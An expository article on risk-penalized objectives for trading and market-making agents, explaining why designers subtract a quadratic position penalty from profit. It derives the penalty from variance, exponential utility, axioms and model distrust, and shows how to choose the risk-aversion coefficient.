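# Average profit minus a quadratic penalty on positions as an objective for learning agents

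## Positions, profit and risk

A program that trades without human supervision must repeatedly decide how much of an asset to hold, and its designer must give it a number to maximize. Expected profit alone doesn't determine how much to hold, so designers commonly subtract from each period's expected profit a penalty proportional to the square of the amount held. The program then maximizes the long-run average of the result. Weighing profit against risk goes back to the portfolio theory of the 1950s, and researchers now also build it into the goals of agents that learn by trial and error.

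### Position, price change and profit

An agent's position is the signed amount of an asset it holds over a period. An agent that owns 100 shares has a position of +100, and one that has borrowed 100 shares and sold them (a short sale) has a position of −100. A short seller gains when the price falls, because it can buy back the shares it owes for less than it sold them for. Market makers, dealers who stand ready to both buy and sell, call their position inventory.

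Profit is the change over a period in the agent's cash plus the market value of its position, net of trading costs. Abeille, Serie and colleagues (2016), in *LQG for portfolio optimization*, write it as a piece of accounting: the value of the new position at the new market price, minus the value of the old position at the old price, minus the cash that the agent spent on trades in between. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares at a market price of $50.00, buys 20 more at an average of $50.10, and sees the market price finish at $50.30. Its profit is 120 × 50.30 − 100 × 50.00 − 20 × 50.10, or $34. One reaches the same $34 by multiplying the full 120 shares by the price change of 30 cents and taking off $2, the cost of having bought 20 shares at 10 cents above the market. In symbols,

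profit = x(t)·r(t+1) − cost(t),

where x(t) is the position from time t to time t+1 and r(t+1) is the change in the market price over that period.

Valuing a position at the market price is somewhat artificial, because the agent may not be able to sell all of it at that price. Abeille and colleagues point out that over any period that starts and ends with no position, the valuations cancel, leaving only the prices at which the agent traded. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), a simulation study with several market makers, uses a stricter valuation, based on quotes at which the agent could close its position.

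The price change has a part that the agent can predict and a part that it cannot:

r(t+1) = p(t) + ε(t+1).

The signal p(t) is the expected price change given what the agent knows at time t. The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Signals come from statistical analysis of past data. For example, *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) forecasts commodity futures from their returns over the past five days, twelve months and five years.

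In trading, noise is usually much larger than the signal. In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) trained trading agents with noisy rewards in three simulated markets. In two of them, the standard deviation of the noise was ten times that of the signal. If noise of that size follows a bell curve, an agent that bets in the direction of a typical signal still loses money in about 46 periods out of 100.

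### Why expected profit sets no limit to size

If trading is free, the expected profit over the next period is x(t)·p(t), because the noise averages zero. This is linear in x. With a signal of 2 cents a share, 100 shares earn $2 on average and a million shares earn $20,000, so expected profit grows without limit as the position grows. When the signal is negative, the same is true of short positions. When the signal is zero, every position has the same expected profit.

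In a footnote to *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) observed that an investor who cared only about expected return and could sell short would put "an infinite amount of money" into the best security. He rejected that rule and proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. This is the origin of trading expected return against variance.

Trading costs do not generally limit the size of positions. If the agent pays a fixed fee per share, expected profit and fees both grow in proportion to size, so a signal that justifies buying one share justifies buying a million. Costs that grow with the square of each trade, as when large orders push the price against the buyer, limit how fast the agent trades rather than how much it holds. *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (Smerlak, 2026) solves a problem with such costs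 and a penalty on positions. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal position becomes a running total of past signals, which wanders farther and farther from zero.

A designer can also impose a hard cap on positions. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) gives the exact best strategy for an agent with a cap and a fixed cost per share: it switches between the largest permitted long position and the largest permitted short one whenever the signal passes a threshold. The cap limits the position, but crudely, because the agent holds the same amount whether the signal barely passes the threshold or is three times as large, and the variance of the price noise does not affect the position.

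### Variance, utility and the certainty equivalent

Variance is the average squared deviation of a quantity from its mean. Once the agent knows its signal, the variance of its next profit is σ²x², because the position multiplies the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 cents a share, an agent with 100 shares and a 2-cent signal expects a profit of $2, with a standard deviation of $50. With a million shares and the same signal, it expects $20,000, with a standard deviation of $500,000. Each tenfold increase in position multiplies expected profit by ten and variance by a hundred, so even a small penalty on variance exceeds expected profit once the position is large enough.

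Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to every level of wealth. The agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse, meaning it would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble.

The certainty equivalent expresses this in money, as the sure amount that the agent values as much as a given gamble. Consider a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and an agent with exponential utility, −exp(−γW), where W is wealth and γ, the risk-aversion coefficient, is 0.01 per dollar. The toss pays $50 on average, but this agent values it the same as a sure $38. The $12 difference is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most that an agent would give up to remove the risk. The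 premium increases with γ. The objective uses the quadratic position penalty, (γ/2)σ²x², as the risk premium on holding x units of the asset through one period.

### Two agents that learn from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, which is the information it can use to decide what to do. It then takes an action and receives a single number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent isn't shown the right action, so it learns by trying actions and adjusting its policy to favor those that bring more reward over time. The reward defines the whole goal, so the agent has no incentive to avoid a risk that its designer left out of the reward.

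Two agents serve as examples throughout. The trader deals in a single asset and has a signal that fades:

p(t+1) = s·p(t) + noise.

The persistence s lies between zero and one. Chaouki and colleagues set it to 0.9, at which about a third of today's signal survives, on average, after ten periods. Persistence matters once trading costs money, because a position bought on a lasting signal keeps earning after the agent has paid for it. The agent's state is its current position and the signal, its action is the amount to buy or sell, and its reward is profit minus a penalty on the position. The agents that Chaouki and colleagues trained were given neither the rule that generates the signal nor the formula for the reward, so they had to learn a policy from the rewards they received.

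The market maker quotes a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell. When it completes a trade on each side, it earns the difference, called the bid-ask spread. *Optimal market making* (Guéant, 2016) explains that a wider spread earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. Buyers and sellers seldom arrive together, so in the meantime the market maker carries inventory that it doesn't want for its own sake.

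Suppose the market price is $50.00, and a market maker offers to buy at $49.95 and sell at $50.05. If a customer sells it 100 shares, the market maker gains $5 by buying 5 cents below the market price. If the price falls to $49.50 before a buyer appears, the inventory loses $50 in value. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) starts from a reward with these two parts, the spread captured on trades and the revaluation of inventory. Over a full trading episode, they add up to the change in cash plus inventory, with the inventory valued at the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the best ask).

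Guéant's market price has no predictable part, so p is zero and inventory earns nothing on average. A market maker that cares only about expected profit is therefore indifferent to its inventory, which drifts with customers' orders, whereas the trader seeks an infinite position. Lejmi similarly objects that the pure-profit reward does not penalize large positions, even though they make the reward swing more. A penalty on inventory gives the market maker a reason to adjust its quotes. When it owns too much, it lowers both quotes, so that customers sell less to it and buy more from it.

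A learning market maker has much more to observe and decide than the trader. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026), the market maker's state includes the best prices, the volumes on offer near them, recent order flow, its inventory, and the queue position of each of its orders. Its action divides a limited quantity among immediate trades and standing offers at several prices.

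### The objective and its symbols

The trader's objective is to find the policy that maximizes

lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[ Σ ( x(t)·p(t) − cost(t) − (γ/2)σ²x(t)² ) ],

where E denotes the expectation and the sum runs over the periods from 0 to T−1. For the market maker, the spread that it captures takes the place of x(t)·p(t).

When trading is free, the agent can treat each period separately. It should add to its position until one more share would add as much penalty as expected profit. This position, x = p/(γσ²), is called the cost-free target or the Markowitz position. With the 2-cent signal, the 50-cent noise and a γ of 0.001 per dollar, the target is 80 shares, with an expected profit of $1.60 and a penalty of $0.80.

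This objective involves three choices that researchers have made differently. The first is the form of the penalty. Cheridito and Weiss penalize the absolute size of the inventory rather than its square. The second is the coefficient, which can equal γσ²/2, tying it to variance, or be a free number φ that the designer tunes. The third is how to add rewards over time. Abeille and colleagues take the long-run average. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen use a discounted sum, which weights a reward t periods ahead by β^t, where the discount factor β is below one. Guéant uses a fixed closing date for the market maker.

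From here on, γ is the risk-aversion coefficient and φ is the whole factor in front of x². Notation varies across the literature, and γ and λ in particular have different meanings in different works.

| Work | γ | λ | Charge for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen | risk aversion | scale of trading costs | (γ/2)σ²x² |
| Guéant | risk aversion | arrival rate of trades | (γ/2)σ²x² |
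| Abeille and colleagues | – | risk aversion | λ × variance of profit |
| Chaouki and colleagues | discount factor of the learning algorithm | position penalty | λx² |
| Smerlak | strength of price impact | position penalty | (λ/2)x² |
| Cheridito and Weiss | inventory penalty | – | γ\|x\| |

The λ of Abeille and colleagues thus equals γ/2, that of Chaouki and colleagues equals γσ²/2, and Smerlak's equals γσ². Using a value from one work in another's formula can therefore introduce an error of a factor of two, or of a factor as large as the price variance. Chaouki and colleagues set λ to 0.3, which corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient γ of only 0.006 because their noise has a standard deviation of 10.

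## Why the penalty is quadratic

A designer can arrive at the penalty (γ/2)σ²x² by penalizing variance directly, by giving the agent a utility function, by deriving that utility function from axioms, or by assuming that the agent distrusts its own forecasts. These approaches all lead to the same formula, but they need different assumptions and give γ different meanings. The penalty is also practical, because quadratic objectives are unusually easy to solve.

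### The variance of a position

The position x multiplies the noise, so the agent's next profit has variance σ²x², where σ² is the variance of the noise. This holds for any noise distribution, including non-normal ones, as long as σ² is finite and doesn't depend on x. If the agent is willing to give up a constant amount of expected profit to remove each unit of variance, the penalty is quadratic in x. The calculation doesn't explain why an agent should care about variance.

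A penalty on variance can give a negative value to a gamble that cannot lose money. The coin toss discussed earlier, which pays $100 or nothing, has a mean of $50 and a variance of 2,500. With γ at 0.01 per dollar, the mean minus γ/2 times the variance is $37.50, close to the $38 at which an agent with exponential utility values the toss. If the prize rises to $1,000, the mean is $500 and the variance is 250,000, so the same calculation gives −$750. An agent that followed it would pay up to $750 to avoid the gamble, while an agent with exponential utility would value the gamble at $69. Feys (2026) proves in *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework* that, however small the coefficient on variance, some gamble that cannot lose money receives a negative value.

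### Exponential utility

The penalty rests on firmer ground if the agent has exponential utility and the noise follows a bell curve. The agent's expected utility from holding x units for one period is

E[−exp(−γx(p + ε))] = −exp(−γxp) · E[exp(−γxε)].

The exponent in the last factor, −γxε, follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance γ²σ²x². The average of the exponential of such a quantity is the exponential of half its variance, so expected utility equals

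−exp(−γxp + γ²σ²x²/2) = −exp(−γ·[xp − (γ/2)σ²x²]).

A sure amount C has utility −exp(−γC). Comparing the two expressions gives the certainty equivalent,

C = xp − (γ/2)σ²x².

The formula is exact for positions of any size. The agent's starting wealth multiplies both utilities by the same factor, which cancels. Holding the 80-share target from the earlier example for one period is worth as much to the agent as a certain 80 cents.

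For other smooth utility functions, the formula is an approximation that holds for small gambles. Suppose a gamble has mean m and variance v, and the agent has wealth W and utility u. Expanding u around W to second order gives an expected utility of about

u(W) + u′(W)·m + ½u″(W)·(v + m²),

while a sure amount C gives about u(W) + u′(W)·C + ½u″(W)·C². Setting the two equal, and noting that C² and m² nearly cancel when the gamble is small, leaves

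C ≈ m − ½A·v, where A = −u″(W)/u′(W).

A is the agent's absolute risk aversion at its current wealth, and it takes the place of γ. Under most utility functions, A varies with wealth. With logarithmic utility, for example, A is 1/W, so an agent with $1,000 treats small gambles as if γ were 0.001 per dollar. If its wealth doubles, that value falls to 0.0005.

A gamble is small here when γ times its standard deviation is well below one. The 80-share position has a standard deviation of $40, so the product is 0.04. For a million shares it is 500, and the approximation is useless unless utility is exponential and the noise follows a bell curve. Even with exponential utility, other kinds of noise add further terms. The next term is γ²/6 times the third central moment of profit, which measures how lopsided the gamble is. The quadratic penalty omits this term, so it does not account for the extra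 danger of rare large losses.

Under exponential utility, the risk penalty grows faster than the position, whatever the distribution of the noise. Feys shows that the certainty equivalent of twice a gamble, at risk aversion γ, is twice that of the original gamble at risk aversion 2γ. An agent that doubles its position therefore values each share as an agent twice as risk-averse would at the original position. When the noise is normally distributed, doubling risk aversion doubles the penalty per share, so doubling the position quadruples the total penalty.

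### Two models of a market maker

A single-period model leaves out how risks build up over time. Guéant studies a market maker that quotes continuously until a closing date T. The market price follows a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, with variance σ² per unit of time. Customers arrive at random, independently of the price noise, and each trade a fixed lot of Δ shares.

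Final wealth consists of cash plus inventory at the market price, minus a cost of liquidating what is left. Guéant considers two objectives that earlier researchers had used:

- Model A: maximize E[−exp(−γ · final wealth)].
- Model B: maximize E[final wealth − ½γσ² ∫ x(t)² dt], where the integral runs from 0 to T.

Avellaneda and Stoikov popularized Model A in 2008, and Model B is typical of work by Cartea and Jaimungal. The quadratic penalty is an assumption in Model B. Model A has no explicit penalty on inventory before the closing date, so any such penalty must be derived from the model's assumptions.

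Guéant solves both models by dynamic programming, which works out the best achievable value of the objective from every possible situation. A situation consists of the time, the cash, the inventory and the price, written S. In both models, cash and the market value of inventory separate from everything else:

- Model A: best value = −exp(−γ · [cash + xS + v(t,x)]).
- Model B: best value = cash + xS + v(t,x).

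The function v(t,x) is the amount of money by which the market maker's situation is better or worse than the market value of what it owns. It includes the spreads that the market maker can still expect to earn and the burden of its inventory. In both models, v satisfies an equation of the form

−∂v/∂t = (gains from trades) − ½γσ²x².

The left-hand side is the rate at which v grows with the time remaining. Extra time brings more trades, but the inventory penalty subtracts ½γσ²x² per unit of time.

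In Model A, this penalty comes from the curvature of the exponential. Random price moves reduce the average of a curved, risk-averse value function by half the variance of the moves times the size of the second derivative. Differentiating the exponential twice with respect to the price gives a factor of γ²x², so the loss is ½σ²γ²x² times the size of the value function. Converting from utility to money divides by γ, which leaves ½γσ²x². This result is exact if the price is continuous, because the price then makes only tiny moves in a tiny interval of time, but the derivation fails if the price can jump. In Model B, the value function is linear in the price, so price moves average out, and the objective itself includes the same ½γσ²x² penalty.

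The models differ in how they count the gains from trades. Suppose a trade would improve the market maker's situation by g dollars, counting both the spread it earns and the change in v. In Model B, the possible trade contributes its arrival rate times g. In Model A, it contributes its arrival rate times (1 − exp(−γg))/γ, which is less than g. With a γ of 0.001 per dollar, Model A counts a $5 gain as $4.99 and a $500 gain as $393. Both market makers dislike uncertainty about the price, but the one in Model A also dislikes not knowing whether a customer will come. Guéant calls this additional risk non-execution risk and gives it its own coefficient, which equals γ in Model A and zero in Model B.

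The difference affects the quotes. Guéant derives approximate formulas for a market maker far from its closing date, when the arrival rate of trades falls exponentially, at rate k, with a quote's distance from the market price. In both models, the two quotes fall linearly as inventory rises. Each quote also includes a fixed markup, which is 1/k in Model B and the smaller amount ln(1 + γΔ/k)/(γΔ) in Model A. If customers trade Δ = 100 shares at a time and each extra 5 cents of distance cuts their arrival rate by 63%, the markup in Model B is 5 cents. In Model A, with risk aversion γ of 0.001 per dollar, the markup is 4.99 cents and the quotes respond to inventory only 0.1% more strongly than in Model B. With γ of 0.1, the markup falls to 4.05 cents and the response is 11% stronger. A market maker that worries about missing trades therefore quotes more competitively, but with moderate risk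 aversion and small lots, the quadratic penalty gives almost the same quotes as exponential utility.

### Five axioms

So far, exponential utility has itself been an assumption. Economists often choose it because it is easy to work with. Feys instead proposes five axioms for how a market maker should value its strategies, and proves that they leave no alternative:

- Cash-additivity: a sure extra dollar raises a strategy's value by one dollar.
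- Normalization: a strategy that is certain to end with zero wealth has a value of zero.
- Concavity: if a strategy's final wealth is a weighted average of what two others would produce, its value is at least the weighted average of theirs. At the start, its value is strictly higher unless the two final wealths differ by a fixed amount.
- Strong dynamic consistency: if the market maker will value one strategy at least as highly as another at some later date, whatever happens until then, it already does so now.
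- Law-invariance: at the start, two strategies whose final wealth has the same probability distribution have the same value.

The only valuations that satisfy all five are the certainty equivalents of exponential utility,

−(1/γ) · ln E[exp(−γ · final wealth)],

with one valuation for each positive γ. The proof begins at the closing date, when nothing is uncertain. Cash-additivity and normalization then make a strategy's value equal to its final wealth. Dynamic consistency carries this ranking back to earlier dates, so two strategies that are certain to produce the same final wealth must have the same value throughout. Feys then applies a theorem that Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009. It leaves only the exponential family and its two extremes, in which the agent considers only the average outcome or only the worst one. The strict part of the concavity axiom rules out both extremes.

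The axioms exclude several common attitudes to risk, including a dislike of drawdowns, which are falls in wealth from an earlier level. If a trader is sure to end the day $1,000 ahead, the axioms require it to be indifferent to whether it was down $50,000 at noon. Many trading firms, however, stop a trader whose losses during the day pass a limit. Feys acknowledges this as a real limitation. A firm can still impose a loss limit as a rule about which strategies are allowed, but it cannot build a dislike of drawdowns into the valuation. For the same reason, the axioms exclude a dislike of holding inventory in itself.

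Logarithmic and power utility fail cash-additivity because they make the value of a gamble depend on the agent's wealth. Their exclusion is perhaps the most debatable, since a fund whose capital doubles will usually want to take larger positions, and the axioms allow that only if somebody resets γ. Feys accepts that γ may depend on slow-moving quantities such as a trading desk's capital, but not on its profit during the day.

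Markowitz's trade-off between mean and variance, when applied to final wealth, fails dynamic consistency. Feys gives an example in which an agent values wealth at its mean minus half its variance and chooses between a gamble and a sure loss of 50 cents. The gamble starts with a coin toss. After heads, the agent gains or loses $1 with equal probability, and after tails it receives $5. Once the coin has landed on heads, the gamble has a mean of zero and a variance of one, so it is worth −$0.50, the same as the sure loss. After tails it is worth $5. The agent will therefore like the gamble at least as much as the sure loss after either result. Before the toss, however, the gamble has a mean of $2.50 and a variance of 6.75, so it is worth about −$0.88 and the agent prefers the sure loss. An objective that adds up a separate penalty for each period avoids this conflict, because a plan that is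 best for the whole sum is also best for whatever part of the sum remains.

Bank regulators measure market risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in a given fraction of the worst cases. This measure also fails dynamic consistency. Feys notes that a weaker consistency axiom would admit some related measures, so the uniqueness of exponential utility depends on the strong version.

The running penalty φx² doesn't satisfy the axioms either, because two strategies can end with the same wealth but incur different penalties if they carried different inventories along the way. Feys therefore regards it as a second-order approximation to exponential utility for small inventories, with φ = γσ²/2. In the simplest case, a market maker holds x shares from time t until T without trading. Its profit has variance σ²x²(T − t), so exponential utility lowers its certainty equivalent by (γ/2)σ²x²(T −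 t). The running penalty over the same time adds up to φx²(T − t), which equals that reduction only if φ = γσ²/2.

Feys describes this value of φ as forced, which is true if the designer has already chosen γ. A designer who starts from φ can pick any positive number, since each corresponds to some γ. The relation becomes restrictive only when volatility changes or the agent trades several assets.

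Feys also states that, with this φ, exponential utility and the running penalty give exactly the same best quotes when volatility is constant, but Guéant's equations contradict this. The two models charge the same amount for price risk but treat non-execution risk differently, which is why the markup in the earlier example was 4.05 cents under one objective and 5 cents under the other.

### Distrust of the forecast

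An agent that is not averse to risk can also arrive at the quadratic penalty if it doubts its model of the market. *Algorithmic Trading with Model Uncertainty* (Cartea, Donnelly and Jaimungal, 2017) starts with a market maker that cares only about expected profit and has a hard cap on its inventory. Because the market maker suspects that its model is wrong, it chooses the strategy that does best under the most damaging alternative model, with a handicap for alternatives far from its own.

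The handicap uses relative entropy, which measures how easily data could distinguish one probability model from another. If the true average price change is p + d instead of p, the relative entropy per period is d²/(2σ²) for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is 50 cents, an agent needs about 2,500 periods of data before a 2-cent error is two standard errors from zero. Noisier prices make errors harder to rule out, so the handicap is smaller.

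Let θ be the agent's degree of distrust. For a position x, the agent assumes the error d that minimizes

x(p + d) + d²/(2θσ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives x + d/(θσ²) = 0, so the agent assumes an error of d = −θσ²x. It fears a falling price when it owns the asset and a rising price when it is short, and it fears a larger move when its position is larger. Substituting this back gives

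xp − θσ²x² + (θ/2)σ²x² = xp − (θ/2)σ²x².

This is the certainty equivalent from before, with distrust θ in place of risk aversion γ. With θ at 0.001 per dollar and 50-cent noise, an agent that holds 80 shares assumes that its forecast is 2 cents too high. If its signal is 2 cents, the assumed error cancels the signal exactly, so the agent expects no gain from another share and stops buying. The cost-free target p/(θσ²) is always the position at which the assumed error equals the signal.

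Cartea and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds in continuous time. A market maker that distrusts only its estimate of the price's average drift has the same value function and posts the same quotes as one whose objective subtracts a running penalty on squared inventory. (Their φ excludes the variance, so it equals θ/2, whereas φ here equals θσ²/2.) In one of their examples, θ is 20 and the price has a standard deviation of 1 cent over one second. A market maker that owns three shares acts as though the price were falling by 0.6 cents a second. If it fully trusted its drift estimate, volatility would not affect its quotes.

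They also let the market maker distrust its assumptions about how often customers arrive and how far from the market price they are willing to trade. When it distrusts these assumptions and the drift equally, it solves the same equation for v as in Guéant's Model A, with trades of one share and exponentially declining arrival rates. When it distrusts only the drift, it solves the equation of Model B. Another way to interpret the difference between the two models is therefore that the market maker in Model A doubts its assumptions about customers as well as its price forecast. Feys gives the general result that the certainty equivalent under exponential utility equals the lowest value, over all alternative models, of expected wealth plus 1/γ times relative entropy.

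Cartea and colleagues tested whether distrusting its model helps a market maker by simulating a market that differed from that model. Orders temporarily pushed the drift of the price up or down, customers arrived in clusters, and the distances at which they would trade kept changing. The researchers ran 30,000 simulations of 300 seconds for each combination of settings. Distrust of the model's drift considerably raised the ratio of average profit to its standard deviation. This is evidence that a quadratic penalty can help even an agent with no aversion to risk, but it comes only from a simulation designed to contain the kind of error the agent was guarding against.

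An observer cannot tell from the agent's positions whether it dislikes risk or distrusts its forecasts, but the designer can, because the designer chooses the coefficient differently in each case. For risk aversion, the coefficient depends on how much loss the agent's owner can bear, and for distrust, it depends on how good the forecasts are.

The result also depends on the form of the handicap. Suppose the agent instead considers all errors between −b and b equally plausible and rules out larger ones. The most damaging error then has size b and works against the position, which reduces expected profit to xp − b|x|. The penalty is therefore proportional to the absolute size of the position instead of its square.

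### Linear policies and closed-form solutions

The quadratic penalty is popular largely because it is convenient. Its derivative is linear, so the best position, p/(γσ²), is a linear function of the signal.

The advantage carries over to many periods if trading costs are quadratic and the signal follows a linear rule, as the trader's fading signal does. Suppose the value of the future is a quadratic function of the agent's position and signal. Then the total the agent maximizes today is quadratic in its trade, and the best trade is a linear function of its current position and signal. Substituting that trade back into the total gives another quadratic function, so the same argument applies to each earlier period. The designer only has to calculate a few coefficients, rather than a separate decision for every combination of position and signal. Abeille and colleagues and Gârleanu and Heje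 Pedersen both rely on this property.

A quadratic penalty is even more useful with several assets. It becomes γ/2 times the variance of the whole portfolio, which is still quadratic in the positions. A table of decisions for ten assets, with 21 possible inventories in each, would need about 17 trillion entries. Guéant avoids such a table by approximating v as a quadratic function of inventory, which gives approximate formulas for the quotes with any number of assets. He reports that major banks in Europe and Asia use an earlier version of these formulas, derived for exponential utility.

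Linear demand also makes it easy to calculate equilibrium prices, at which traders together want to hold exactly the shares that exist. Suppose that 100 traders each have a γ of 0.001 per dollar, face 50-cent noise, and expect the next price to be $50.00. At a current price of P, each wants (50 − P)/0.00025 shares. If 8,000 shares exist, each trader holds 80 in equilibrium, so the price must be $49.98. In general, the price is below its expected future value by γσ² times the number of shares per trader. With most other utility functions, each trader's demand would depend on its wealth, and the price would usually have no formula.

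These points help explain why researchers use the penalty even when they don't assume exponential utility, but they aren't evidence that the penalty describes anyone's real attitude to risk.

### Other penalty shapes

Designers also use penalties that aren't quadratic. The simplest way to compare them is by the position each one produces when trading is free. As before, the agent adds shares until the penalty on one more share equals the signal.

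In the table, the quadratic penalty uses the same γ and noise as before. The absolute penalty is 1.5 cents a share. The exponential penalty is c·(exp(a|x|) − 1), with a = 0.0173 per share and c = $0.29. The hard cap is 80 shares. All except the absolute penalty give a position of 80 shares for a 2-cent signal.

| Penalty | Best position for a positive signal p | 0.5 cents | 1 cent | 2 cents | 4 cents | 8 cents |
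|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, (γ/2)σ²x² | p/(γσ²) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Absolute, b\|x\| | 0 if p < b, unlimited if p > b | 0 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Exponential in \|x\| | 0 if p ≤ ac, otherwise ln(p/(ac))/a | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Hard cap at M | M | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The absolute penalty adds the same amount for every share, like a fixed trading fee, so it doesn't limit the position, and the trader also needs a cap. Any risk measure that doubles when the position doubles has the same problem. The standard deviation of profit is σ|x|, so an agent penalized in proportion to it also holds either nothing or as much as it can. With normally distributed noise, so does an agent penalized in proportion to expected shortfall.

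The absolute penalty works better for a market maker with no signal. The market maker's best inventory is then zero, as it is under the quadratic and exponential penalties, but the penalties differ in how strongly they push it back to zero. Under the absolute penalty, getting rid of one share reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the agent owns ten shares or a thousand. Under the quadratic penalty, the reduction is about a hundred times as large with a thousand shares as with ten. A hard cap gives the market maker no reason to reduce its inventory within the limit when trading is free.

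With the exponential penalty, the agent ignores weak signals and responds cautiously to strong ones. In the table, each doubling of the signal beyond half a cent adds only 40 shares. This caution may help if very strong signals tend to be errors in the data. But the designer must choose two numbers, and neither follows from the variance of the price or from a standard utility function.

The quadratic penalty lets positions grow in proportion to the signal, without limit. If a data error makes the signal a hundred times too large, the position is also a hundred times too large. A cap is an easy remedy, and Guéant includes one in both of his models, where the market maker stops bidding once its inventory reaches a set limit. With a cap, a trader with no trading costs holds p/(γσ²) shares or the maximum allowed, whichever is smaller.

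## What the risk-aversion coefficient means and how it is set

The risk-aversion coefficient γ affects how much of an asset an agent with a quadratic penalty holds, so the designer has to choose a value for γ. When trading is free, γ affects only the scale of the agent's positions.

### The cost-free target

When trading is free, the value of holding x shares is xp − (γ/2)σ²x². Its derivative, p − γσ²x, is zero at the cost-free target, x = p/(γσ²), where the value is greatest.

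Suppose the signal p is $0.50 a share, the noise has a standard deviation σ of $10, and γ is 0.001 per dollar. The target is 0.5/(0.001 × 100), or 5 shares. The expected profit is $2.50, with a standard deviation of $50, and the penalty is 0.0005 × 100 × 25, or $1.25.

At the target position, the expected profit is p²/(γσ²) and the penalty is p²/(2γσ²), so the penalty is always half the expected profit. An agent that holds k times the target gets k(2 − k) times the maximum value of the objective. Setting γ too low is therefore worse than setting it too high by the same factor. If γ is twice as large as it should be, the agent holds half the right position and loses a quarter of the value. If γ is half as large as it should be, the agent holds twice the right position, where the penalty cancels the whole expected profit, and it does no better than if it held nothing.

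The standard deviation of profit at the target is |p|/(γσ). Dividing expected profit by it gives the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of profit per unit of risk. The ratio is |p|/σ, or 0.05 in the example, and does not depend on γ. An agent with a γ of 0.0005 would hold 10 shares and expect $5 with a standard deviation of $100, which is the same ratio. A designer can use γ to choose how much risk the agent takes, but needs better signals to raise its Sharpe ratio.

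### Why trading costs break the scaling

Suppose the designer halves γ and the agent doubles every position. Expected profit doubles, and so does the penalty, because half the coefficient multiplies four times the square. If the agent pays a fixed fee per share, its fees double too, so the best plan is the old one with every position doubled, and the Sharpe ratio after fees stays the same.

When the agent doubles its positions, costs that grow with the square of each trade's size quadruple. If the 5-share agent pays $0.50 a period in such costs, it nets $2 with a standard deviation of $50, a Sharpe ratio of 0.04. At double the size, it earns $5, pays $2 and nets $3 with a standard deviation of $100, so the ratio falls to 0.03. The agent can limit the rise in costs by trading more slowly, but it then spends more time away from its target.

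With quadratic costs, halving γ lowers the Sharpe ratio by the same amount as doubling the cost coefficient. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen therefore interpret their high-cost case as the strategy of a larger investor. When they doubled trading costs in their test on 15 commodity futures, the annual Sharpe ratio of their best strategy after costs fell from 0.58 to 0.53. Both figures are probably too high, because they fitted the forecasts to the same data.

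In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) plotted the return that stock portfolios earned after trading costs at each level of risk. Without costs, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the Sharpe ratio. With costs, it bends downward as risk increases and is lower for investors with more money.

### Units and conventions

Expected profit is in dollars, so the penalty must be too. The variance σ²x² is in squared dollars, so γ is measured per dollar. A γ of 0.001 per dollar equals 1 per thousand dollars.

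γ describes an attitude to amounts of money, so it doesn't depend on how the designer divides up time or counts the asset. The penalty coefficient φ = γσ²/2 depends on both, through σ². In the example, φ is 0.05. Suppose the designer splits each period into four. If the noise is independent from one period to the next, its variance is proportional to time, so σ² falls from 100 to 25, while the signal falls to 12.5 cents. With γ still at 0.001, the target remains 5 shares. If the designer forgot to divide φ by four, the target, p/(2φ), would be 1.25 shares.

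Stock splits cause the same problem. After a two-for-one split, each new share has half the signal and half the noise of an old one. The agent should hold 10 new shares in place of 5 old ones, so φ must fall to a quarter of its old value while γ stays the same.

*Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) omits the factor of one half, as Abeille and colleagues do, so its formula for the best portfolio contains 1/(2γ). A designer who copied its coefficient into an objective with γ/2 would double every position. When trading is free, doubling the positions reduces the benefit of trading to zero.

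Boyd and colleagues subtract γ times the variance in their objective and state that it matches the exponential utility 1 − exp(−γR) when the return R follows a bell curve. The derivation given earlier shows that the matching penalty for this utility is γ/2 times the variance, so their objective corresponds to 1 − exp(−2γR).

With several assets, x becomes a list of positions and the penalty becomes (γ/2)xᵀΣx. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each asset's noise and the covariance of each pair. For two assets, the penalty is

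(γ/2)(σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + 2cx₁x₂),

where c is the covariance. The target is (γΣ)⁻¹p, with p now a list of signals. Suppose two assets both have the signal and noise of the earlier example, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The agent should then hold about 2.8 shares of each. If its designer gave each asset a separate penalty φx², it would hold 5 of each, as though the two risks were unrelated. A single γ is enough for any number of assets, because differences in volatility and correlation are all in Σ.

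### Choosing a value

A designer can ask the agent's owner what sure amount they would accept in place of a gamble. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) uses this method for exponential utility. It treats the stated amount as the certainty equivalent and solves for γ:

γ = 2 × (mean − stated amount)/variance.

(It also adds a term to the variance for uncertainty about the mean.) For the earlier coin toss for $100, an answer of $38 implies a γ of about 0.01 per dollar. But the gamble must be about as large as the risks the agent will take. With exponential utility and a γ of 0.01, a coin toss for $1 million is worth only $69, and hardly any owner would agree.

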